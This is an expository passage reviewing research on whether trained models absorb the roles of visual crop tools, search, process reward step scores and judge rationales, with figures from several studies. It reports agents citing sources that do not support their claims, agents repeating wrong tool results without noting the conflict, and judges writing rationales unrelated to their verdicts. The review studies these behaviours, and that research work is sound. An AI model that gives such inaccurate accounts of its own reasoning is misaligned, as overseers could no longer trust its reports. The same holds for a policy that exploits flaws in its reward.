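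The real results resembled the invented ones. Harm fell steadily in both models. Call gain rose early and then levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL, but fell throughout in Qwen3-VL. Each model's calls became more successful on the questions it had failed at the start, but hardly improved on those it still failed without the tool. Most of the progress in tool use therefore came on questions the model had learned to answer without the tool.

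To summarise a whole training run, Ma and colleagues computed a tool share. Write $f(t)$ for the change in tool-free accuracy since the start of training and $\Delta(t)$ for the change in the gap $G$. The share is

$$S_{\text{tool}} = \frac{\int |\Delta(t)|\,dt}{\int |f(t)|\,dt + \int |\Delta(t)|\,dt}$$

The tool's share of the drift was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. The share adds up the size of the drift over the whole of training, so it can't be read as the fraction of the final improvement that came from the tool. A gap that opened halfway through training and closed by the end would raise the share without affecting the final accuracy. A shrinking gap also counts as much as a growing one. The gap shrank for Qwen3-VL because accuracy rose both with and without the tool, but faster without it.

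The share also leaves out the tool's effect before training. Qwen3-VL started at 53.0% without the tool and 61.2% with it, a benefit of about eight points. Qwen2.5-VL initially scored lower with the tool (42.2%) than without it (48.4%).

Repeating the training without the tool gave a more direct test of where the improvement came from. When tested without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL reached a final accuracy of 0.644 if it had been trained without the tool and 0.636 if it had been trained with it. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 0.678 and 0.681. Training with the tool therefore neither helped nor hurt the models' accuracy without it.

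This is a mild form of absorption. After training, Qwen3-VL could answer some questions from the whole image, where before it had needed a crop. The image encoder stayed frozen during training, so the language model must have learned to make better use of detail that was already in the encoding. The tool didn't cause this, since the same training would have improved the model's unaided answers even if no tool had been available.

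Ma and colleagues collected 370 questions on which Qwen2.5-VL failed without the tool before and after training, and also failed after training with the tool available. It made no call on 271 of them. Two of the researchers examined 100 of these and judged that the model should have called the tool in 82. On the remaining 99 of the 370, the model called the tool but cropped the wrong place in 52 and answered wrongly despite a correct crop in 37. No component had absorbed the tool's role in these cases, since the answers were wrong. The failures may persist partly because GRPO gives no signal when all eight attempts at a question fail.

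Most of the calls that rescued an answer were sensible. Two doctoral students and the AI model Gemini 3 Pro reviewed every such call at the end of training, and Ma and colleagues counted a call as sensible only if the students and Gemini agreed. That was 174 of 187 calls (93%) for Qwen3-VL and 52 of 82 (63%) for Qwen2.5-VL. The tool therefore still had uses after training, particularly for the model that could already use it before training. However, the raters saw only calls that rescued an answer, which are a small part of all calls.

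### Calls that make no difference

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests what the other calls do by replacing every crop a model requested with a crop from a random place in the same picture. The model received the replacement during its run, so it could react to it. The table gives accuracy on VStar, one of the benchmarks Ma and colleagues also used. The last column gives the share of runs that Wang and colleagues class as "calling without looking", where they measured it.

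| Model | No tool (%) | Tool (%) | Tool, random crops (%) | Calling without looking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 72.8 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | – |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 70.7 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 34.6 |

DeepEyes did as well with random crops, or with no tool at all, as it did with its own crops. This may be because most of the confidence it gained came from making a call, regardless of which crop was returned. Wang and colleagues measured the probabilities the model gave to the multiple-choice options just before and just after a call, and computed the right option's lead over the strongest wrong one. That lead grew by an average of 0.412 with the crop DeepEyes had requested and 0.359 with a random crop.

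A run counts as "calling without looking" if the right option already led by more than 0.95 before the first call, or if no crop in the run added at least 0.01 more than a random crop did. The model had committed to its final answer in writing before the call in about 58% of these runs, compared with 28% of runs that used the tool well.

By this measure, the crop was redundant in 71% of runs of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, yet random crops cut the model's accuracy from 91.1% to 30.4%. Part of this drop is an artefact, because the model often detected that it had received the wrong crop and repeated the request until it ran out of calls, which happened in 59% of runs. But when Wang and colleagues forced the models to answer at that point, accuracy was still well below normal. A tool result can therefore add nothing when it is consistent with the answer the model already has, and still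 greatly reduce accuracy when it is not. Retrieved passages had the same effect on reader models that already had the correct answer.

The tool's benefit also came from a small share of runs. For the same model, the one-fifth of runs that used the tool well contributed 7.6 points, more than the net gain of 6.9 points.

An earlier experiment on DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner reached a similar conclusion with a weaker test. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, replaced the crops in finished transcripts with crops of the wrong region and left the written reasoning unchanged. This barely affected accuracy, whereas inserting small errors into the reasoning changed it a lot. However, the text after a crop may describe what the crop showed, so the model could still have that information after the swap. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping crops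 during the run, and DeepEyes was still unaffected.

The number of tool calls is a poor guide to whether they matter to the answer. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that calls increase as models learn.

Across a range of models, one study found an average of 0.93 unnecessary tool calls per question on questions that needed no outside help, and the number of calls grew by as much as 65% over training. A model can take over a tool's function while calling the tool more often.

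### When memory and the tool disagree

If models in general had absorbed the roles of their tools, a wrong tool result would do little harm. For ready-made language models it does a great deal. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, asked models 542 factual questions without a tool, then asked again with a tool result that the researchers had written. Four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had these rates:

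| Model's own answer | Tool result | What the model did | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Kept its own answer | 6.5–17.1 |
| Wrong | Right | Followed the tool | 86.0–93.1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Repeated the tool's answer | 78.4–86.0 |

When a tool returned a wrong result, a 70-billion-parameter model kept its own right answer in only 21% of cases. None of the 120 responses that followed a wrong tool result mentioned a disagreement. In two of four model families, a probe of the network's internal state found the right answer ranked near the top while the model wrote the wrong one, so the model still had the knowledge to answer directly, but the tool result overrode it.

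*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) extends this to 14 models and three tools: web search, a second language model and a program that runs code. The agents adopted corrupted search results in 68.0% of cases, and corrupted results from each of the other two tools in more than a third. Some agents questioned the result in their reasoning, or stated the right answer, but still gave the user the wrong one.

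In other experiments, models relied on memory much more often. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* contrasts Longpre and colleagues' experiment with swapped names, in which models kept to memory 47% of the time, with a later experiment in which they followed the text 96% of the time. It attributes the difference to the quality of the false evidence, because the later experiment used fluent passages written to support the false answer. Presentation also affects some models. When Varlamov and colleagues showed the same false value as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result, one model followed it 35 percentage points less often and another 11 points less, while three showed no clear change. *Task Matters* (2025) adds that the same passage can help or hurt depending on whether the task calls for the passage or for the model's own knowledge.

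These results are evidence against the general claim that capable models ignore their tools, but they are weaker evidence about whether the models need them. A model that abandons a right answer when a tool contradicts it could have given that answer without the tool. Also, absorption should develop when a model is trained on final answers with the tool in place, and most of these models were not trained that way.

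### Search agents trained on final answers

The closest thing to a direct test is *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026), which built a medical agent that searches clinical guidelines and research abstracts, lists claims with citations and then answers an exam question. The agent first learned by imitating search sessions whose claims the evidence supported. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer then raised its accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but it also raised the share of claims that had no citation, or cited a source that did not support them, from 16.5% to 31.8%.

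Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to answer from memory and add the justification afterwards. To check, they replaced everything the agent retrieved with irrelevant text. Its accuracy fell by only 5 points, compared with 17 for a version trained to ground its claims in the evidence. This is good evidence that the finished agent relied little on its searches, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning reduced that reliance, because the comparison is with a differently trained agent rather than the same agent at an earlier stage. They did measure the rise in unsupported claims in the same agent, before and after reinforcement learning.

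The link between tool calls and answers is similarly loose in general search agents. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge whether an agent's reasoning made proper use of the passages it had just retrieved. On Natural Questions, an agent called Search-R1 gave the exact answer 48.0% of the time, and its reasoning passed the judge in 68.5% of cases. DeSA-7B was almost as accurate, at 46.8%, but its reasoning passed in only 25.5% of cases. Both agents were trained on final answers. As with the VAEs, accuracy gives almost no indication of how differently the systems work inside.

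Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, tracked this tendency during training. They compared their method with one that rewards each step for making the right answer more probable, which a step can do simply by recalling the answer. Under that reward, the share of runs that relied on the model's prior knowledge instead of the retrieved text kept rising, even among runs that ended in a right answer.

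The same kind of reward can produce the opposite fault. *EchoSpec* (2026) observes that a reward for matching the expected answer also rewards a search agent for stopping at the first passage that states an answer. An agent trained this way may rely on what it retrieves without weighing it, for example by treating several copies of a false claim as independent confirmation.

### Fresh facts and exact calculation

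In the toy pipeline, the direct route could not take over the upstream job when it had no way to compute $x^2$. Similarly, a model should be unable to take over the job of a search engine that returns last week's news, and *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) largely confirms this. Without search tools, models correctly answered up to 44.5% of the questions in existing search benchmarks in at least one of four attempts. But every model scored below 2% on 335 new questions that each depended on a fact published in the previous 90 days. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) also uses recent news to make it harder for models to answer without searching.

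Agents need the tool to answer questions about fresh facts correctly, but this doesn't make them good at searching. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that more than half of their queries started from the model's own ideas rather than from anything it had retrieved, and that agents often failed to use helpful evidence once they had it. Starting from a guess is harmless on old questions, because the guess tends to be right, but it doesn't help the agent answer new ones.

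The protection is also temporary, because next year's model will have been trained on this year's news. A search step that today's model needs may be redundant for its successor. Medical exam questions, by contrast, draw on knowledge that changes slowly, which may be why Chen and colleagues' agent lost so little without its evidence.

The evidence is thinner for exact calculation. A language model cannot multiply two very long numbers unaided, but the models that Viteri and colleagues trained could add fifteen numbers by writing out partial sums. For sums like these, a model can replace a calculator. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) found that conflicts between tools and memory caused the most trouble in science and mathematics, which suggests that models can produce answers to such tasks without the tool. None of these experiments tracked whether a model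 relied less on a code tool as training progressed.

### Rewards for useful calls

The simplest remedy is to reward tool calls, but it works badly. Ma and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 for correct responses that used the tool. Qwen2.5-VL then called the tool more often, which raised both call gain and call harm, while Qwen3-VL hardly changed. Liu and colleagues attribute empty crops to rewards of this type, because the rewards do not depend on what the crop contains.

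A second approach pays for correct intermediate outputs. *CodeV* (2025) uses a judge model to check that each crop clearly shows the object in question, and it keeps this reward near zero on tasks that need no search, where it would only encourage pointless calls. Liu and colleagues reward crops from which another model can answer the question, and prefer small ones. Chen and colleagues make the reward for a right answer conditional on the evidence:

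$$R = r_{\text{answer}} \cdot \mathbb{1}[r_{\text{faith}} > 0] + 0.5\, r_{\text{faith}} + \text{smaller terms}$$

Here $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average score for how well the cited sources support each claim, but it is set to −0.5 if any claim scores 0.7 or less. If a correct answer has three claims that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the agent gets nothing for the answer and loses 0.25. If the third claim had also scored 0.9, the agent would have received 1.45. With this reward, the rate of unsupported claims fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%, slightly above that of the agent trained on answers alone. Without the condition on the answer reward, the rate of unsupported claims was 12.8%.

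None of these rewards requires the model to use what it has correctly produced. It could make a perfect crop, or cite a source that fully supports its claim, and still base its answer on something else. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but their agent lost 17 points without its evidence, which suggests that it did come to depend on that evidence.

Guo and colleagues reward reliance itself. After each search, they compute how probable the agent's next step $a$ is when it can see the retrieved text $E$ and when that text is masked:

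$$s = \frac{1}{m}\Big[\log \pi(a \mid h, E) - \log \pi(a \mid h, \text{masked } E)\Big]$$

where $h$ is everything before the search result and $m$ is the number of tokens in the step. A step that the model would have written anyway scores about zero. In their 7-billion model, use of supporting evidence was 21.9% with a final-answer reward and 48.5% with this reward alone. But use of irrelevant evidence also rose, from 11.3% to 28.9%, because the score is just as high for a step that follows a misleading passage. Combining the two rewards gave 60.7% and 9.1%, and the average answer score rose from 0.372 to 0.504. Each reward apparently covers the other's weakness.

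Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, ask the model for its answer before a call and again after it has reasoned about the result. With $r$ equal to 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the value of the call is

$$\Delta = r(\text{answer after}) - r(\text{answer before})$$

A tool call receives a reward of 2 if it turns a wrong answer right and −2 if it turns a right answer wrong. If the answer was right both before and after the call, the reasoning before the call is credited. If it was wrong both times, the call is not penalized, so that training does not discourage calls on hard questions, where Qwen2.5-VL often failed to make them. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1% over twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best comparable visual agent, though the agents also differed in ways other than their rewards.

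The difference $\Delta$ covers everything after the first answer, including the extra reasoning. DeepEyes's confidence in the right option rose almost as much after a random crop as after a real one, and $\Delta$ would count such a gain as a benefit of the call. Subtracting the effect of a random crop, as Wang and colleagues do when they measure a call, would remove this gain but require more computation for every call in training.

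## Reward models, their step scores and their written rationales

A judge model that scores an agent's crops or citations may receive a rubric (a list of criteria) and may write a rationale before giving its verdict. A process reward model scores each step, and a formula combines these scores into a total. The verdict or total then becomes the reward for training another model, called the *policy*.

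| Upstream | Downstream | Can the downstream stage do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Verdict | Yes. The judge also sees the response and can go by a general impression. |
| Rationale | Verdict | Yes. One network writes both, and the responses stay in its context. |
| Scores for the early steps | Total score | Partly. The formula sees only scores, but the network has read the whole solution by the time it scores the last step. |
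| Verdict or total | Policy | No. The policy's reward depends on this number alone. |

A policy has no signal besides the reward model's verdict with which to correct a bad one, so it learns to produce whatever the reward model rates highly. A person can use the rubric, the step scores or the rationale to predict those ratings only if the verdict depends on them.

### When the final step decides the score

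A process reward model should catch errors inside a solution, including those that leave the final answer correct. To choose among several solutions, developers often multiply each solution's step scores, or take the lowest, and pick the solution with the highest result. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 gets 0.22 by the first method and 0.3 by the second, while a solution with four scores of 0.8 gets 0.41 and 0.8. The first solution loses under both methods because of its one low score, so the position of the lowest score shows which step the choice depends on.

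In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a language model write eight solutions to each problem, scored the steps with several openly available process reward models, and recorded which step scored lowest. Four of these models gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of the solutions. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a drift from judging the process to judging the answer.

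The position of the lowest score is weak evidence by itself. Some final steps contain real mistakes, and a model that detected an early error might score each later step lower, which would also put the lowest score at the end. Solutions with a right answer and a faulty step are a better test, because a model can't find the fault by judging only the answer. ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution, includes such cases. On these, the four models found the error between 14% and 28% of the time, averaged over four sets of problems. Two models that Zhang and colleagues trained found it 54% and 58% of the time, and put their lowest score on the final step much less often.

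### Step labels estimated from final answers

Human labels for individual steps are expensive, so many developers estimate them. They cut a solution off after a given step, have a language model complete it several times, and count how many completions reach the right answer. If $k$ of eight completions succeed, the soft label is $k/8$, and the hard label is 1 if $k$ is at least 1 and 0 otherwise.

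Such a label measures the chance of eventual success rather than whether the step is correct, so it can be wrong. The completing model may recover from a mistake, which gives a faulty step a good label, or it may fail to finish a hard problem from a correct step, which gives that step a bad label.

This also helps explain the low scores on final steps. Once a solution has stated its answer, nothing remains to complete, so the label depends only on whether the answer is right. In a wrong solution, the estimated chance of success can stay moderate for many steps and fall to zero at the end. A model that had learned its labels perfectly would often score the last step lowest. At least three of the four models that Zhang and colleagues singled out got their step scores, directly or indirectly, from final answers.

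In the toy pipeline, no term in the loss scored the upstream output. A process reward model, by contrast, gets a label for every step. But when those labels are estimated from final answers, they train the early scores to predict the outcome, which the last score predicts more accurately.

The best way to combine step scores depends on how the training labels were made. When the labels are estimated success chances, each step's score estimates the chance that the whole solution succeeds. If three steps each score 0.8, the solution's chance is still 0.8, but multiplying the scores gives 0.51. Zhang and colleagues found that, for models trained on these labels, the last score alone led to better choices than the product or the minimum. The product and the minimum worked better for models trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge.

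They also compared the three kinds of label directly. The table's third column shows how often the solution chosen from eight had the right answer. The last column shows an $F_1$ score that combines accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one.

| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Right answer chosen (%) | Finding the first error ($F_1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
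| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two rankings are opposite. The differences in the third column are only about a point, and a majority vote among the eight answers scored higher than all three, at 66.2%. But a developer who selected models by that column would choose the one that was worst at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues blame this selection for much of the drift, though their study can't fully separate the effect of selection from that of the labels, since both reward attention to the answer.

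Their remedy keeps a training example only if the sampled completions and a language model judge agree on where the error is. This filter kept about 40% of the data. A model trained on the filtered data found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

### Learning to judge steps from outcomes alone

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that a model can learn to judge steps from final answers alone. In their method, TIPS, a language model thinks through a solution in writing, labels each step right or wrong, and then judges whether the final answer is right. The reward is 1 if this last judgement is correct and 0 if not, and the step labels are not scored.

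Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's $F_1$ on ProcessBench from 63.8 to 77.7, and raised that of a version built for longer reasoning from 60.3 to 85.2. Two older methods also learn step scores from outcomes, but without written reasoning. They reached only 45.3 and 41.5 on the first model, even with 197,000 solutions.

The explanation Fan and colleagues offer is that a line of thinking that finds the actual mistake is more likely to end in the right verdict, so training reinforces it. They support this with an inequality. Let $Z$ be the written thinking, $Y$ the true step labels and $D$ whether the answer is right. $R$ is what the network has computed from the problem and solution before it writes anything, and $P_e$ is the error rate of its verdicts. Then

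$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information the thinking adds about the steps. The terms on the right are the difficulty of judging the answer at a glance, the uncertainty left by wrong verdicts, and the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the step labels are known.

Suppose that half the answers are right and the model can't tell which at a glance, so the first term is 1 bit. If 90% of the model's verdicts are right, the second term is 0.47 bits. If the step labels determine whether the answer is right, the third term is zero, and the thinking must carry at least 0.53 bits about the steps. If the model could already judge 90% of the answers correctly at a glance, the first term would be at most 0.47 bits and the lower bound would be zero or less. A strong direct route removes the need for the intermediate output, as it did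 in the toy pipeline.

However, the guarantee does not ensure that the thinking locates any error. If the step labels determine whether the answer is correct, then the statement "the answer is wrong" already gives some information about the steps, because it implies that at least one is faulty. Thinking that contained only the correct verdict on the answer would therefore satisfy the inequality.

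The case therefore rests on the experiments, which are good. When Fan and colleagues removed the written thinking, the same training raised step $F_1$ by only 0.7 points instead of 13.9, and verdicts became less accurate. Part of the reason is that the model's outputs then hardly varied, which left GRPO little to compare. Training the model to solve mathematics problems did not improve its step judgements, so better problem-solving doesn't explain the gain. Two annotators with doctoral-level training read the model's feedback on 60 solutions and found that it had located the first error correctly in 47 and had also explained it accurately in 38 of those.

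Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved differently from the other models. Its verdicts improved quickly during training, but its step $F_1$ peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suggest that it learned a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions. Absorption would produce this pattern, and the outcome reward alone would not have revealed it. Gains were also small on records of agents at work, between 2.5 and 5.4 points on average. When an agent fails by leaving something out, no step is visibly wrong, so checking the steps helps less with the verdict.

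### Right verdicts with unsound rationales

Comparing two open-ended responses is even less like checking a proof, because there are only two possible verdicts, surface features such as length and layout often predict the right one, and no list of correct steps determines the answer. The reasoning behind TIPS implies that rewarding the verdict should do little to improve the rationale in this case.

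Suppose a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One response offers sympathy and a short list of suggestions, while the other explains the biology of anxiety and recommends more practice. A generative reward model prefers the first response, as it should, but its rationale praises the bulleted list. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, use this example to illustrate *spurious correctness*, the share of correct verdicts that come with an unsound rationale:

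$$\text{spurious correctness} = \frac{\text{correct verdicts with an unsound rationale}}{\text{all correct verdicts}}$$

A grader model uses a reference rationale to judge whether the reward model's rationale is sound. It identifies the factors that decided the comparison, such as a factual error, and checks whether the reward model's rationale includes them.

Two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, chose the better response 74.1% and 74.7% of the time on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, but their spurious correctness was 40.0% and 59.0%. Lai and colleagues then used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on independent tests kept improving under Qwen3-14B and collapsed under RRM-32B.

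This shows clearly that verdict accuracy is a poor guide to how a reward model will perform in training. It is weaker evidence that unsound rationales caused the collapse, since two different models differ in many ways. A comparison of training methods on the same starting model is more informative. These results are for HelpSteer3:

| Starting model | Reward for | Accuracy (%) | Spurious correctness (%) |
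|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No further training | 72.9 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Verdict only | 72.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Verdict and rationale | 73.1 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | No further training | 74.1 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 75.5 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and rationale | 76.3 | 29.2 |

Training on verdicts alone made the larger model's rationales worse and left the smaller model's about the same. Two other benchmarks showed the same pattern, with spurious correctness rising about nine points for the larger model and one or two for the smaller. R-Align, the method Lai and colleagues propose, gives the reward only when the verdict is correct and the grader accepts the rationale. It lowered spurious correctness for both models.

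The policies trained with these reward models match the theory less closely. With the 14-billion-parameter models as judges, the policy's average score was 59.1 with no further training of the judge, 59.4 with verdict-only training and 61.7 with R-Align. So verdict-only training raised the judge's spurious correctness by seven points without lowering the policy's score. Lai and colleagues also report that the share of cases with both a correct verdict and a sound rationale correlates at 0.947 with the policy's performance, compared with 0.366 for accuracy. But they had only a handful of reward models, and the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that accuracy was unlikely to correlate strongly with anything.

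### Matching human reasons one by one

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, use a finer measure called *rationale consistency*, the average share of human experts' reasons for a preference that a reward model recovers. They split the experts' explanation into separate reasons and have the reward model list its own. A language model then scores how well the reasons match, and each reason can count in only one match.

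In one example, the user wanted advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts gave four reasons for their preference, including that one response left out the game's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 recovered three of the reasons, scoring 75%. The smaller o3-mini chose the same response but scored zero. It credited the better response for its label, "Under 100 Characters", without counting the characters in either response. Across the whole benchmark, the two models were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

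For training, Wang and colleagues multiply two rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. $R_{\text{rationale}}$ is higher when more of the human reasons appear in the model's list and when they appear earlier. Suppose there are four human reasons, and the first and third items on the model's list match two of them. The share of items so far that match is 1 at the first item and 2/3 at the third, so the rationale reward is $(1 + 2/3)/4 \approx 0.42$. Because the two rewards are multiplied, the total is zero if the verdict is wrong or if none of the model's reasons match.

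| Reward for | Consistency on HelpSteer3 (%) | Consistency on creative writing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.1 | 23.9 |
| Verdict only | 21.1 | 16.8 |
| Verdict × rationale | 37.2 | 25.3 |

During training, the two methods earned almost the same reward for their verdicts, but their rationales diverged. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under the verdict-only reward and fell almost to zero under the gated reward. Consistency improved a lot on the kind of data used in training but only a little on creative writing, where the main benefit was preventing a decline.

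The verdicts improved along with the rationales. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with the gated reward averaged 82.9% accuracy on two difficult benchmarks, compared with 76.8% for the verdict-only reward. Policies trained with a larger gated model scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0%. As with the supervised text modules in the neural module network, the rationales improved without making the final result worse.

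Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the rationale. The rationales became more correct, but the model then gave verdicts that contradicted them. Although the researchers report no figures for this, it shows that one network can write a good rationale without basing its verdict on it.

They call correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that phrase usually describes a model that behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later, and these experiments give no evidence of such a motive. A reward that doesn't depend on the rationale is enough to explain the decline.

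### Unsound, or unused?

Spurious correctness and rationale consistency both compare a rationale with a reference. They measure whether the rationale is correct, not whether the reward model relied on it to reach its verdict. A reward model that writes an unsound rationale may have based its verdict on that rationale or reached the verdict some other way.

One reward model favours bulleted lists, which is a bad reason for a verdict, but its rationale describes the decision accurately. The other identifies the kinder response directly from the text and then writes whatever rationale comes easily. Only the second model fits absorption, because its verdict step now does the evaluation that the rationale was meant to do.

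Lai and colleagues argue that the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed because it learned to exploit superficial features that the reward model favoured. If they are right, the reward model's verdicts depended on those features, so this is a case of relying on bad reasons. If the verdicts had rested on sound but unwritten judgement, the policy would have improved despite the poor rationales. The 14-billion-parameter model with verdict-only training fits absorption better, because its rationales deteriorated while its verdicts remained as useful for training as before. Neither experiment tested what the verdicts relied on, so both readings remain guesses.

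Stronger judges mostly had better rationales. Based on capacity alone, we would expect the opposite, because stronger judges need their rationales less. GPT-5 with extended reasoning had a spurious correctness of 11.7% on HelpSteer3, compared with 44.8% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Size doesn't fully explain the results, since RRM-32B did worse than the Qwen model. Extended reasoning lowered the rate in three of the four model families where Lai and colleagues tested its effect, and raised it for DeepSeek-V3.2.

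These comparisons are evidence against the prediction that stronger models write worse rationales, but they provide little evidence about whether the models rely on those rationales. A strong model can write a good rationale that it didn't need, just as a reader model that can name Germany's capital without retrieval can still cite a relevant passage about Berlin.

The ranking may also favour Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference rationales, graded the other models' rationales against them, and came out best, with a spurious correctness of 5.6%. For HelpSteer3 it wrote the references by merging human reviewers' comments, but for the other two benchmarks it had only the correct verdict and supplied the reasons itself. Human annotators agreed well with its grading on 53 cases ($F_1$ of 0.90). However, the check didn't test the references, and all 53 rationales came from one other model, so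 it doesn't rule out that Gemini favours reasons like its own. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a preference can have several valid justifications, but they take the low rates of the strongest models as a sign that the references are objective enough, though strong models could also agree because they learned from similar data.

R-Align also used references from Gemini in training, so some of the fall from 40.0% to 29.2% may reflect learning to write like Gemini. The policies were better too, which suggests that the reward models also learned something more useful. This objection applies less to the measure that Wang and colleagues use, because its reasons come from people and replacing the model that does the matching barely changed the scores. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons.

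Some studies directly measure how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that training on outcomes can make a model more accurate without making its answers depend more on that reasoning. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) describes a fact-checking model that settles on a verdict within the first few steps of generating its text but still changes it if its justification is corrupted, so an early verdict doesn't prove that the rationale has no effect. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes testing judges by altering cues irrelevant to quality and observing whether the ranking and the explanation change.

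### Rationales as decision certificates

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) drop the reference in *Judging the Justification*. They treat a rationale as a *decision certificate*, an argument that should justify the verdict by itself, and score it in three ways.

Soundness measures whether the evidence supports each claim and whether each conclusion follows from earlier claims. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it rests on. Coverage measures whether the rationale addresses the important issues, which another language model lists without seeing the rationale. Decision support measures whether the verified claims are enough to establish the verdict, regardless of what is true about anything the rationale left out.

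The last of these takes a short calculation. For code and science questions, the criteria have fixed weights: 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a rationale establishes that response A is more correct and response B is clearer, does not mention the other criteria, and chooses A. In the worst case, B wins on both of the missing criteria, and A's lead is

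$$0.40 - 0.15 - 0.25 - 0.20 = -0.20$$

The verdict could be wrong even if every claim in the rationale is true. If the rationale also establishes that A follows the instructions better, the worst case becomes $0.40 + 0.25 - 0.15 - 0.20 = +0.30$, and the verdict holds whichever response is more complete. Decision support is the worst case rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which gives 0.40 for the first rationale and 0.65 for the second. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on another.

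When a model judges the same pair of responses correctly several times, a verdict-only reward treats all the judgements alike. Sun and colleagues use the certificates to tell them apart, training the model to prefer the judgement with the best certificate over the one with the worst. Adding these pairs of judgements to verdict-only training raised accuracy on one benchmark from 46.7% to 52.9%, counting a judgement as correct only if it stayed correct when the responses were swapped. Agreement with human reasons also rose, although the training used no human rationales. This partly addresses the concern that the score merely reflects the preferences of the models that compute it.

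A sound rationale may still have no effect on the verdict. A judge might form its preference first and then write a sound and complete argument for it, and that argument would earn full marks. When Sun and colleagues edited a response so that an important issue changed, their trained models updated the rationale more often than the original models did. This result links the rationale to the evidence but doesn't show that the verdict depends on the rationale. Sun and colleagues state that their analyses do not establish that the rationales reflect how the model decides.

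### Predicting verdicts from the rubric

A judge can also score a response without really applying the rubric's criteria, or it can neglect the response itself. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested for the second problem in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* by training a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the rubric text alone. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, had decided whether medical answers met criteria written by clinicians. Without access to the answers, the classifier predicted the verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on passes and fails, so the classifier couldn't score well just by always predicting the more common verdict.

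A careful judge could also produce this result, even though it looks damning. Suppose half the criteria are demanding, such as naming an exact starting dose, and 90% of answers fail them. The other half are easy, and 90% of answers pass. A classifier that only distinguished demanding criteria from easy ones could then predict 90% of the verdicts of a judge that read every answer and made no mistakes. The classifier's accuracy reflects how difficulty is distributed among the criteria as much as it reflects the judge's behavior.

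Bagaria and colleagues recognise this problem and add a more direct test, in which they gave the judge pairs of answers, one written to meet a criterion and one written to violate it. The verdict changed in the right direction in only 186 of 493 pairs and stayed the same in 219. This is better evidence that the judge's verdicts depended too little on the answers, although another small model wrote the answers and some may not have met or violated the criterion as intended.

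Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) interpret the classifier's success differently. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, they argue that verdicts are predictable from the rubric because the rubric sets the standard. Depending on the rubric, between 2% and 100% of the same correct reports passed, while changing the judge usually moved the pass rate by only a few percentage points. Much of the strictness comes from requiring a report to pass every check. If each of ten checks independently fails 5% of correct reports, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of correct reports pass.

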